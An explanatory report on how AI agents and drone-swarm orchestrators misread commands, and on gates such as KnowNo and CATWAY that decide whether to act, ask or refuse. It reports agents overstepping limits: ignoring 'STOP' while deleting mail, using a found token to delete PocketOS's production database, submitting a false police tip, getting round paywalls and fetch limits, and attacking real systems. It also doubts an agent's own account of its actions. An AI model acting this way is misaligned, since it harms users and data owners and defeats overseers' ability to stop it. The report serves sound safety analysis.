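The full system took 64% less time than writing the program by hand. Hand-coding is a weak baseline, because its 1,295 seconds include writing and correcting Python code. A map on which operators could draw routes would have been a fairer comparison. The difference in success, 94 versus 87 missions out of 100, could also be due to chance.

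Two methods had shorter average mission times than the full system. One was the plain language model, which lacked the team's background information and worked examples, and the other was the full system without operator review. But timing stopped when a mission failed, so an early crash counted as a short mission. The averages therefore do not show that either method would finish a rescue sooner.

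Without review, the system did well on the simple part of the job, scanning 92.3% of the area compared with 96.2% for the full version. It did much worse when conditions changed or the drones' tasks depended on one another. Of its 100 missions, 19 failed because a drone flew into a wind zone that appeared after take-off, 12 because a badly placed relay lost the radio link, and 7 because of errors in finding a path among the obstacles.

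Operator review added an average of 76 seconds and raised success from 62% to 94%. When operators objected to a plan, the system produced a workable new one in 97% of cases. Operators may have helped partly because they had better information. In Ji and colleagues' example, an operator who has received a weather alert tells the system to avoid the northwest. A system that received the same alert might need less help.

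Ji and colleagues report that workload fell by 42.9% compared with writing the program, but the fall was actually 42.9 points, or 60%. The effect of the review itself on workload is less clear, because one passage of the paper swaps the figures for the system with and without the review.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The US military has tested groups of robots for more than a decade, mostly in simple or choreographed manoeuvres. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes a Navy exercise in which about a dozen boats made very simple movements. Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small drones quickly, missed a key delivery goal. Commanders also could not spare one soldier to fly each drone, which was the larger problem.

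On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor, launched a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The software must turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for vehicles from different makers. DIU offered up to $100 million in total and expected to make several awards (DIU, 2026). Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and are eliminated if they fail to complete one.

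Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives two commands from the guidance to companies. The first, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", names the machines and a standard formation. The second tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The second command is much harder to carry out because the software must decide what counts as a threat, and the order includes no instruction for what to do when one crosses.

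The guidance also requires the software to work when contact with the operator is intermittent. Its display must show realistically whether the operator can reach the machines, "preventing false assumptions of control". Otherwise an operator might believe a stop order had reached five vehicles when only three had received it.

Much of what is known about the competitors comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined with two defence companies. Two of the sources said its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Some defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled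 autonomous drone swarms*.

That limit keeps the language model from controlling motors and weapons, but the model can still send the drones to the wrong bridge when it translates the order. How much protection the limit provides depends on whether the model fills in missing details itself and whether anyone checks its output.

Google withdrew on 11 February, after its proposal had succeeded. Bloomberg reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI competed (*SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech*, 2026) and that Anthropic submitted a proposal (*Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, 2026).

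On 19 November, the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. The announcement, as carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), named no winner and gave no test figures. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how often the competing systems misread an order.

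The Russian research centre Ushkuinik makes similar claims about a system it presented in October for groups of air or ground vehicles. Миронов (2026) reports in *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса* that, according to the developers, the system takes a spoken or typed order, checks whether the machines can carry it out and divides the mission among them. The operator then confirms the start. The report includes no test results.

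The American company Scout AI claims that its orchestrator, Fury, can work out how to instruct an unfamiliar vehicle by reading its documentation, and can give machines new tasks in real time while a person supervises. Szondy (2026) reports in *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* that General Dynamics Land Systems plans to put voice software from Primordial Labs into combat vehicles such as the Abrams tank. The software works without an internet connection, which would help where an enemy jams communications.

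### Human control or human command?

An operator who gives one order to many machines cannot watch each of them closely. Specialists disagree about whether the operator must still be able to step in. Hepworth and colleagues define "meaningful human control" as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. Under this definition, operators need not steer the system remotely, but they must be trained and have clear information and enough time to intervene. The system must also be predictable and well tested, and rules must make people accountable for it.

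Hepworth and colleagues favour "meaningful human command", in which the commander states the intent and the limits, and the machine chooses its own actions within them. Their main argument is that an enemy can jam a radio link, so a machine that needs constant supervision may become useless when soldiers need it most. Close supervision also gives up much of the speed that armies want from autonomous machines. They also argue that responsibility would stay with the people who decided to deploy the machine and set its limits. Human subordinates already work under command.

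The argument for human control is that a machine may misunderstand its orders, and someone should be able to stop it. A commander who cannot reach the machine can answer for a mistake afterwards but cannot prevent it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand machines but have not even defined what it would mean for a machine to understand its mission. The United Nations group on autonomous weapons has replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which keeps the word "control".

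Hepworth and colleagues illustrate command with a fictional story. A driverless vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander has told it to put concealment before speed. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, learns that it did not get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

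The story presents this as good initiative, and it may well be, since the soldier could have died if the vehicle had waited. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it, and the same behaviour would look like disobedience if the detour had led into an ambush. The order was also ambiguous, because "notify me with a recommendation" could mean "tell me and carry on" or "tell me and wait for an answer".

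The 2020 assessment of whether machines can work from a commander's intent was "Yes and No". Hepworth and colleagues upgrade it to "Yes", partly because of this story. But the story was written to illustrate an idea, so it cannot show how often real machines would choose well. Multi-drone tests are less encouraging. In the study by Ji and colleagues, 38% of missions failed when no operator reviewed the plan, even though the planning system was built for that one kind of mission.

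That review took place before take-off, so it could work even where a radio link might fail later. The two sides differ most over what a machine should do after it loses contact. An earlier proposal for human command (Devitt, 2023) suggests settling such questions in advance, as patients do when they record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak. For the bridges, the operator could add, "If you lose contact, finish filming the bridge you are at, then come home by the approved route."

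## How do software agents misread what they are told to do?

Suppose an engineer in the roads department types "clean up the old test data" to an agent with access to the department's database.

### From an instruction to a deletion

One of the agent's functions runs database commands. The language model might look through the tables, find one called "bridge_measurements" and make a tool call with this command:

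```
DELETE FROM bridge_measurements
WHERE type = 'test' AND recorded < '2026-01-01';
```

The command deletes every row marked "test" from before 2026. The engineer's request was ambiguous in several ways, so the model had to choose an interpretation. "Clean up" can mean deleting data, moving it to an archive or, among people who analyse data, correcting errors in it. "Old" is vague, so the model chose a date. Its worst guess was about "test data", by which the engineer meant invented records that programmers had used to try out the software. In this table, "test" marks load tests, in which engineers park heavy lorries on a bridge and measure how far it bends. The command is valid, so the database would run it and delete years of real measurements.

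Before running the command, the database checks the agent's permissions. The agent identifies itself with a credential, often a token, a string of characters that grants access. If the engineer gave the agent a personal token, the agent can delete anything the engineer can. A token with fewer permissions might have blocked the deletion, but the database cannot check what the engineer meant.

Many databases can undo a deletion until the program confirms it, a step called committing. But many tools commit each command automatically, and after that only a backup can restore the rows. The agent's report may not reveal the mistake. "Deleted all test data from before January" would be true, but the engineer would take "test data" to mean the invented records.

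Longer jobs give the agent more chances to go wrong. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat as saying that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, but they often cannot undo a deletion.

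### Networks that derive their own settings

In intent-based networking, an administrator states a goal for a computer network, and software derives the settings. *Intent-Based Network for RAN Management with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an intent as a declaration of what the network should achieve, not how to achieve it. Commander's intent makes a similar distinction.

An administrator might write, "Keep the bridge cameras' video smooth during the marathon." The software has to link "the bridge cameras" to network addresses and "the marathon" to a date and hours. It also has to turn "smooth" into measurable targets, called service-level objectives, such as at least 5 megabits per second for each camera. Then it needs settings for every device between the cameras and the control room.

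*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) describes how the system then verifies the settings, looks for conflicts with other intents and deploys the result. Afterward, the system monitors the network and adjusts it whenever the network drifts from the intent. This could make a misreading hard to remove. If the software linked "the bridge cameras" to the wrong cameras, it might restore the wrong settings each time a technician corrected them by hand.

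The same paper notes that a goal rarely corresponds to just one set of settings, and that manufacturers add ambiguity by using the same term for different things. For example, Cisco uses "trunk" for a link that carries several separate networks, while some HP switches use it for several links bundled into one.

*NetInspector* (2026) measured how well language models translate such goals. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of the output is right) with recall (how much of the required output is there):

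F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model with no examples, or a few | 0.10–0.19 |
| Language model with relevant examples retrieved for each request | 0.53–0.57 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned for the task | 0.67 |
| Older neural network, not a large language model | 0.60 |

Most of the fine-tuned model's errors were omissions. For every 100 items that belonged in the translations, it left out 47 (recall 0.53) and produced about 7 wrong ones (precision 0.89). An administrator could easily miss the omissions because most of the items in the output would be correct.

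A November study, *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026), got much better results with small models that turned goals into service-level objectives using a live snapshot of the network. The best model reached an F1 of 0.943. The difference in scores shows that "translation accuracy" depends heavily on what the software has to produce and what information it receives. It doesn't show that small models are better than GPT-4.1, because the two tests required different outputs.

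### The same request in other words

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the models would reject invalid goals, such as an administrator's request for smooth video from a camera that the network doesn't have. The best configuration accepted four of the 195 invalid goals, or about 2%.

The researchers then rephrased the requests in realistic ways. With the new wording, the best-performing models rejected invalid goals less often in 15 of 16 configurations, which means they more often went ahead when they should have refused.

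If rephrasing made no difference and each configuration were equally likely to get better or worse, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 1,900 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because related configurations probably fail on the same requests. In the count, a drop of one rejection also matters as much as a drop of fifty. Still, a company that tests its system only with tidy, standard phrasing will probably overestimate how reliably the system refuses bad requests from busy staff. Separate tests are needed to show whether the same is true of agents that delete files or send e-mail.

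### "Isolate the infected machine"

Security teams use agents to isolate infected machines, which means cutting them off from the network so that malicious software cannot spread. The alert that prompts the order may identify the machine only by its network address, and many networks reassign addresses. An address that belonged to an infected laptop at nine o'clock may belong to a healthy payroll computer at ten. An agent that isolates whichever machine has the address at ten would stop the payroll and leave the laptop connected.

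"Isolate" is also ambiguous. It could mean blocking the machine's internet access, blocking every connection except the security team's, or switching the machine off, which would erase evidence in its memory.

An agent told to isolate any infected computer also has to decide which computers are infected. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 computers are infected, and the agent judges each computer correctly 99% of the time. It would isolate about 10 infected computers and about 100 healthy ones.

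Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, told Goldman about building agents that investigate security alerts. The agents search databases of known threats and look for unusual behaviour before deciding whether to escalate a case. A wrong decision either blocks legitimate customers or lets an attacker in. Vootkuri gave no error rate, but his example shows that blocking when in doubt is not necessarily the safe choice.

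### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her e-mail to an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software she had installed on a computer at home. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her instruction and a screenshot of the conversation.

The screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old mail. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping "until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

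Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a shorter version when the whole gets too long for the language model to process at once. She said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that the shortened conversation no longer contained her instruction to wait. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If her explanation is right, the fault could not have appeared there because the conversations never got long enough.

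It is less clear how much mail she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says that it "attempted to delete emails". The broadest command described in the screenshot covered mail from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. The command also used the word "trash", and many mail services let users recover trashed messages for a while.

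Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. Some harnesses hold new messages until the model has finished its current work, so the model may not have received her messages in time. It may also have received them and kept deleting. The screenshot fits both explanations. Changing the harness would fix a delay in delivery, but continuing after receiving the messages would be a fault in how the model responds to orders.

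### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. An agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, and using the model Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setting for trying out changes.

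The agent ran into a credential that did not match. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The request deleted the storage volume that held the production database, which customers were using. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. Crane had created the token to manage internet domain names and did not know it could delete data.

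The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that Railway took two days to recover the missing data.

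In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Users could undo deletions made through Railway's website for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once.

Railway staff already knew about this difference. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to these requests.

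The two companies disagree about other details. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups had disappeared with the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway kept separate copies elsewhere for disasters.

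The table separates the main claims by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent used a valid token to delete a production volume | Crane and Railway agree, and both published the request |
| Railway carried out the request at once, with no way to undo it | Crane and Railway agree, and the earlier support reply describes the same behaviour |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Crane, Railway and the agent agree, but Railway may have relied on Crane for this |
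| The data was gone for good | False: Railway recovered it |
| The agent believed that the deletion would affect only staging | Only the agent's own later statement |

### What the agent's "confession" can prove

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken "every principle" it had been given. Crane calls this reply a confession made "on the record".

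The reply is weaker evidence than that, because a language model writes an explanation by prediction, like any other text. The conversation probably still contained the rules and the commands, so the model could list them correctly. But it had no separate record of why it had produced the deletion request. "I guessed" may be accurate, or it may only be a plausible answer to an upset user asking for an explanation.

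Some of the reply can be checked, and Crane says the rules the agent quoted were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. However, the rule it quoted at greatest length forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume without using Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's literal wording doesn't cover the deletion, although its purpose clearly does.

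An earlier case shows why users should check such statements. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's database. The user later told Fortune (2025) that the agent's account of the deletion was wrong and that he should have challenged it.

### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described several things its Claude models had done during tests and internal work that nobody had intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

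- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool that fetched web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations and left out some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot verify much of the report.

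Philadelphia police confirmed one case, in which an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about the killing that had a form for sending tips to the police.

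Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's claim that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

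Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false lead in a murder case could reasonably count as destructive, because it can waste detectives' time and hurt the victim's family, but the model had to infer this. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents were similarly poor at keeping to unstated limits.

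The other groups differ because the model had already run into a barrier. If a page requires a fee, its owner has made clear that free access is not allowed, and the operator's request for the data does not remove that restriction.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the ones it reported in July and September, which happened during cybersecurity exercises. In one exercise, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*, the testers invented a company name that happened to match a real internet domain, so actions meant for a simulated target reached real computers. In some cases, Claude dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet because its instructions described a simulation.

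Anthropic says the models kept to the exercises throughout, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide evidence of what they had done. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

### Which cases were errors of interpretation?

An interpreter misinterprets a command when it has the command but gives it a meaning the operator did not intend. By that definition, several of these cases had other causes.

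| Case | Main cause | Error of interpretation? |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's agent starts deleting | Instruction lost | No, if compaction removed the instruction |
| Yue's agent ignores the stop messages | Unknown | Unlikely, because "stop" was clear |
| Cybersecurity exercises | Wrong object | Partly: the name pointed to a real company, but Claude also dismissed evidence of this |
| False homicide tip | Limit not stated | Yes |
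| PocketOS | Goal pursued past its limits, possibly with a wrong object | Mostly no |
| Fees, tokens and fetch limits | Goal pursued past its limits | Probably not |

The PocketOS case is the hardest to classify. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says the agent acted "after misinterpreting a routine task". Abdelwahab writes that it "wasn't told to delete a database" and chose deletion as a step towards fixing something else. Abdelwahab's description fits the evidence better, because the agent seems to have understood that it should get the staging environment working but used a method nobody had authorised. If it believed that the volume belonged only to staging, it also made a grounding error, though the only evidence for that belief is its own statement.

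Clearer wording helps with only some of these causes. A ban on submitting forms might well have prevented the false tip. Yue's instruction was already clear, so rewording it would have done little unless the harness also kept it in the conversation.

An agent can violate a clear order even when the order is still in the conversation. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the part of the software that was supposed to enforce such limits.

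Newer models seem less likely to take destructive steps. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, gives a failure rate of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one test and 0.8% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. In a harder test, where the evaluators supplied the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview still behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident.

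## When should the machine act, ask or refuse?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could have asked before sending the request. But an agent that asks before every step leaves the operator with much of the work, so designers need a rule for when a question is worth the interruption.

### Asking when more than one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, an early rule of this kind. In its main example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter.

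The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter, and the software reads off the probability of each one. These probabilities can be misleading, because a model may give 90% to answers that are right only 70% of the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to find out how little confidence a model may have in an answer that turns out to be right. It has five steps:

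1. Collect past commands similar to the ones the robot will receive, and have a person mark the right option for each. KnowNo used 400.
2. For each past command, note the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Set a threshold low enough that the right option reached it in the desired share of cases, such as 80%.
4. For a new command, keep every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
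5. Act if exactly one option remains. Otherwise, ask.

Suppose there are nine past commands, and the model gave the right options probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. For a target of 80%, the method multiplies 0.80 by 10, which is one more than the number of commands, and gets 8. The threshold is therefore the eighth-highest probability, 0.35.

An operator now says, "Film the bridge." The model gives the north bridge 0.48, the south bridge 0.40 and a footbridge 0.12. Two options reach 0.35, so the drone asks whether the operator means the north or the south bridge. If the model had given the north bridge 0.91, only that option would have remained, and the drone would have left without asking.

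The method works because the new command comes from the same source as the old ones. In a ranking of all ten probabilities from highest to lowest, the new command's is therefore equally likely to take any place. It falls below the threshold only in ninth or tenth place, so the right option stays on the list at least 80% of the time.

### What the guarantee covers

If the right option is on the list, either it is the only one or the operator can choose it. Ren and colleagues use this to prove that the robot will complete at least the target share of its tasks. The proof assumes that the operator answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

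The last assumption failed in tests with a real robot in an office kitchen. The target was 85%, and 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in 67% of trials. Without any help, 62% of its plans were right.

The guarantee does not require a good language model, but with a worse one the system needs help more often. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still reached its target for correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases.

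The target is also an average over all commands, so a robot could meet it by getting almost every routine command right and most of the rare ones wrong. The permitted failures include cases where the only option that reaches the threshold is wrong and the robot acts on it without asking. Sun and colleagues add that KnowNo overlooks vagueness, so it would not help much in deciding how far "away from the school" is.

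The guarantee no longer holds if the new commands differ from the past ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that the list of options is then often too short and leaves out the right answer more often than promised. For example, a roads department might set the threshold in a town where every bridge has a distinctive name, then use the system in a city with three "Station Bridges". If the right option falls below 0.35 for 40% of commands there, the list will include it only 60% of the time, even though the software would still show a target of 80%.

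The remedy gives more weight to past examples that resemble the new commands. It needs a batch of new commands, but nobody has to label them with the right answers.

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. The 2026 study *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* found that the share of lists containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74% when a language model also received answers from other agents that all agreed on the same wrong option. On questions where the model had low confidence, it fell from 87% to 47%. A threshold set for one agent working alone may therefore be wrong for the same agent in a team.

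### Putting a price on each mistake

KnowNo counts every failure equally, whether the drone films the wrong bridge or flies over a playground. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, presents a gate, meaning software that decides whether a command may go ahead, that gives each kind of mistake its own cost. CATWAY distinguishes four kinds of command:

- **Clear:** the robot can do it, the rules allow it, and it has one reasonable reading.
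- **Ambiguous:** for example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a workshop with three types of bolt.
- **Infeasible:** it requires an object, place or ability that the robot lacks.
- **Unsafe:** it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone who is not entitled to give it.

The robot should act on a clear command, ask about an ambiguous one and refuse the other two. The table gives the loss for each response.

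| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties reflect Derner's priorities rather than measurements. A needless question has a penalty of 1, and carrying out an unsafe command has a penalty of 20. Asking about an unsafe command has a penalty of 2 because a person who insists might persuade the robot to go ahead.

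The gate never identifies the kind of command with certainty, so it uses probabilities. For each response, it multiplies the loss under each kind of command by the probability of that kind, then adds the results to get the expected loss. It chooses the response with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a command must be either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, with probability 1 − p. Acting has an expected loss of 20(1 − p), and asking has one of p + 2(1 − p). Acting is better when:

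20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p)

18(1 − p) < p

p > 18/19

The robot should therefore act only if the command is at least 94.7% likely to be clear. By the same method, it should refuse if that probability is below 40% and ask if it is between 40% and 94.7%. If the command can only be clear or ambiguous, the robot can act at a probability of 83.3%, because the worst mistake is much less serious.

With all four kinds possible, the robot acts when:

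P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

Suppose the drone receives the command "Film the bridge from above", and the gate assigns it probabilities of 0.80 for clear, 0.15 for ambiguous and 0.05 for unsafe.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Unsafe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.80 × 0 = 0 | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Ask | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.15 × 0 = 0 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 | 0.90 |
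| Refuse | 0.80 × 4 = 3.20 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 | 3.65 |

The drone asks, although the command is probably clear. More than half of the expected loss from acting comes from the 5% chance that the command is unsafe.

### When waiting for an answer is costly

CATWAY's table has no separate cost for delay. The following extension is only an illustration, and Derner did not test it.

If the bridge may be about to collapse, every second spent waiting for an answer matters. When the delay adds more than 0.85 to the loss from asking, that loss exceeds 1.75, and under the same rule the drone should act. The flight is no safer, since the command still has a 5% chance of being unsafe. The drone flies only because the delay has increased the loss from asking.

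Urgency may change the other costs too. In an emergency, the cost of refusing a clear command could be far higher than 4. That wouldn't change the drone's choice in this example, because refusing already has the highest expected cost. But suppose a command is equally likely to be clear or unsafe. The expected costs are then 10 for acting, 1.5 for asking and 2 for refusing, so the drone would refuse if delay added more than 0.5 to the cost of asking. If urgency also raised the cost of refusing a clear command above 20, and the cost of delay was high enough, the drone would act despite a 50% chance that the command was unsafe.

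A designer can prevent this with a limit on risk. Derner tested a version of CATWAY that never acts when the probability of an unsafe command is above a set level. With a limit of 3%, the drone in the first example could ask or refuse but not act, however serious the effects of delay.

### Where the probabilities come from

CATWAY asks a language model ten times which of the four kinds a command belongs to, and counts the answers as votes. In an eleventh run, the model rates the command from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A simple statistical model, fitted to 432 correctly labeled household commands, turns the votes and ratings into four probabilities.

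The ratings are necessary because the votes are often unanimous. Derner used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. Across these six set-ups, all ten votes agreed on 74% to 98% of the household commands used for fitting.

Ten votes for "clear" do not mean that the chance of "clear" is 100%. A version of the gate that uses only votes therefore adds a small number, v, to the count for each kind. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of "clear" is (10 + v) / (10 + 4v), and the probability of each other kind is v / (10 + 4v). Putting these into the rule for acting gives:

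10 + v > 5v + 2v + 18v

v < 10/24, or about 0.417

The value of v depends on how often the votes were wrong in the household examples. For two of the six set-ups, v was 0.447 and 0.562, just above the limit, so the gate asked even when all ten votes were "clear" and never acted on a clear command in any test. Adding the ratings fixed this, because two commands with the same votes could then have different probabilities.

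### How CATWAY performed

Derner fitted CATWAY to the 432 household commands, then tested it unchanged on 441 other household commands and 181 commands for two new robots, a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot. Derner also tested it on 198 home-navigation commands from TRUST-NAV, a set from *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026). The table shows the average loss per command across the six set-ups.

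| Method | Model runs | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Shorter version of CATWAY | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Conformal prediction on ten votes | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that includes the loss table | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt that asks for "execute", "ask" or "refuse" | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Model that starts writing the robot's plan | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

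Derner compared CATWAY with each of the last three methods in all six set-ups, making 18 comparisons for each set of commands. CATWAY's loss was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons on household commands, 9 of 18 on the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly higher. Conformal prediction, fitted to the same household examples, did about as well as CATWAY outside the household set.

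The comparison favours CATWAY in some ways. CATWAY had 432 labelled examples and the prompts had none, and the score uses the same losses that CATWAY is designed to minimise. Derner selected CATWAY from 120 versions using only the household examples set aside for fitting, but had already seen test results when defining those versions and the selection rule.

CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe commands in any set-up. Across 852 decisions, it refused 849 times and asked three times. It still did not act when a scripted user replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." But the simple three-word prompt led to only one unsafe action, and the prompt with the loss table led to four before any reply, so the test does not show that CATWAY is safer. In any one set-up, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

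Most of CATWAY's advantage over the simple prompt therefore came from avoiding less serious mistakes, partly by asking more often. On household commands, CATWAY asked 29% of the time, compared with 23% for the simple prompt. It also acted on fewer of the clear commands, 72% compared with 92%.

The tests used only text, and no robot carried out a plan, even in simulation. Derner also wrote the new robots' commands with help from Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to the same family as one of the tested models. Larger models might need less help from a gate. The eleven runs could be done in parallel, but they would still use more computation than one.

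### CLARA, SafeGate and TRUST-NAV

Three earlier gates also choose between acting, asking and refusing, but their thresholds do not come from the costs of mistakes.

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) treats disagreement among a language model's answers as a sign of uncertainty. It sends the model a command 15 times, changing the examples in the prompt and the order of the objects in the scene. For "pick a block", the answers might be the yellow, red and blue block. When the answers differ enough, CLARA asks the model whether the robot can do the job. If the model answers "yes", CLARA asks the user a question. Otherwise, it marks the command as infeasible.

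With its best model, CLARA put 71% of commands in the right category. Its failures included "Cook something delicious for me", for which the model's answers were similar enough that the robot started heating bacon. It also tended to ask the user about objects the robot had not yet seen, even though the robot could have looked for them. CLARA has no category for unsafe commands.

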